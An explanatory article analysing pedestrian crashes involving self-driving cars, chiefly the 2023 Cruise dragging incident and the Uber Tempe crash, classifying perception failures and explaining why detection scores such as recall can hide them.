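According to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, the car would have avoided the woman if the software had commanded braking when she landed in its lane. The software issued the command half a second later. By then it no longer classified her as a pedestrian, and the car braked because the software had detected "occupied space" ahead.

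The software also missed an earlier warning because it checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path. It had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that could lead to a collision. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, which leaves the car another 2.1 seconds to start braking after that collision. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because someone who reacts only when a person lands in the lane takes more than a second to touch the brake.

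Koopman and Exponent largely agree on what happened, but Koopman expects more of the car. He argues that a car that had tracked a pedestrian into traffic, and had then recorded another vehicle hitting her a few feet away, should have treated the situation as dangerous.

The software's ordinary recall figure would have looked good. If it tracked the woman continuously until it lost her, it detected her for 36.3 of the 38.3 seconds before impact, or 95% of the time, even counting everything afterwards as a miss. The other 5% included the only moments when she was lying in front of the car. A benchmark might not have counted those moments, since TU Delft's rules for EuroCity Persons ignore people who are lying down.

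### Why the car moved on

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending partly on where on the car it detected the impact. In this crash, an inaccurate estimate of the woman's position led the software to misclassify the impact as a side collision, so the car started to pull over. Koopman points out that the car's own body blocked much of the laser scanners' view of her just before impact.

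A second error then kept the car from detecting that it was already in the outermost lane, where a car pulling over is supposed to stop. Its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

A camera on the car's left side had the woman's lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 30 m.

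Misclassification did not cause this second movement. Exponent notes that after a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. But in Tempe, each change of label erased information the car needed, so a developer who read only one of the two reports might fix the wrong part of the system.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car could have waited for a person at the remote operations centre to confirm that it was safe to move. Waiting would have prevented the dragging even with the same detector, map and collision software.

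Cruise recalled its software in November 2023. According to the recall notice published by NHTSA, the same wrong response could follow any collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. NHTSA was already investigating whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around people, citing two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall dealt with what the cars did after a collision, so it did not settle that wider question.

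California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permit, alleged that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at their first meeting. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote a report for Cruise, agreed that staff did not mention it but found no proof that they intended to mislead. The firm did not interview the regulators.

### Two deaths in 2026

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man walking across Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) gives the California Highway Patrol's preliminary account. Dashcam video shows the car travelling at about 113 km/h, the man stepping into its path, and the car braking and veering left before its right front corner hit him. Police believe a second vehicle then hit him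 as he lay on the road.

So far, the only evidence that the car was driving itself is the driver's statement to police. The published account doesn't establish whether the driver or the software braked, or when the software first detected the man. With the usual half-second delay and hard braking, a car at that speed needs about 86 m to stop. The pedestrian tests in FMVSS No. 127 only go up to 65 km/h, well below that speed. The software may have detected the man late, or detected him early but failed to predict that he would keep walking. He may also have become visible too late for any system to stop the car. The video alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but the car's internal data could be.

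The other death resembles the Cruise crash in San Francisco. Late on 7 August 2026, a car hit a man in Dallas, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The account does not cover what the Waymo's software detected or whether the Waymo could have avoided him. The similarity is a reason to examine the Waymo's data, but it is not evidence of the same fault.

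### Four kinds of failure

A crash can involve several failures in sequence, so it makes more sense to classify individual moments than whole crashes. This table omits the Vallejo and Dallas crashes because there is too little public evidence to classify them.

| Failure | Example | Would a detection score show it? |
|---|---|---|
| not detected | San Francisco: the woman under the car, apart from a brief detection of her legs | no, unless the test data include people under cars |
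| detected late | San Francisco: the software predicts a collision 0.37 seconds after she lands in the lane | barely, as three or four missed frames |
| detected but misclassified | Tempe: from 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact | only if the class has to match |
| detected but not acted on | Tempe: the one-second pause; San Francisco: the predicted collision between the Nissan and the woman | no |

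The boundaries are not always clear. The San Francisco car had detected the woman long before she landed in its lane, so "late" there means the software was slow to recognise her in her new position. In Tempe, the wrong classification did harm only because of how the tracker and path prediction used it.

Miss rate most directly measures failures to detect a person, but each car detected the woman before impact. Two crashes are far too few to show that such failures are rare. Both cars also had laser scanners, radars and many cameras, whereas an ordinary car with pedestrian AEB may have a single camera. Such a car may be more likely to miss someone completely, and less likely to record evidence of the miss.

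### From one crash to a rate

A crash investigation can establish that a failure mechanism exists. The Tempe crash showed that a car can detect a person for more than five seconds and still hit them. An investigation can also show that a particular score would have missed the problem, as recall that ignores object class would have in Tempe.

Investigators choose cases because someone was hurt. No agency writes a report when software discards a pedestrian's track but the person is out of the way, however often this happens. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and its operators said they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Readers cannot tell from the crash report how many of those people the software also misclassified.

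Even the rate of these crashes is highly uncertain. Cruise called the San Francisco crash its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. For one injury in five million miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million, which is from much worse than the human benchmark Waymo uses to much better.

A developer who knows what failed in a crash can look for the same failure in recordings of drives without crashes. Uber could have counted how often its software changed its classification of a person in the road, how often it discarded the person's tracking history as a result, and how often it then predicted the wrong path. Those counts would have come from thousands of encounters with pedestrians.
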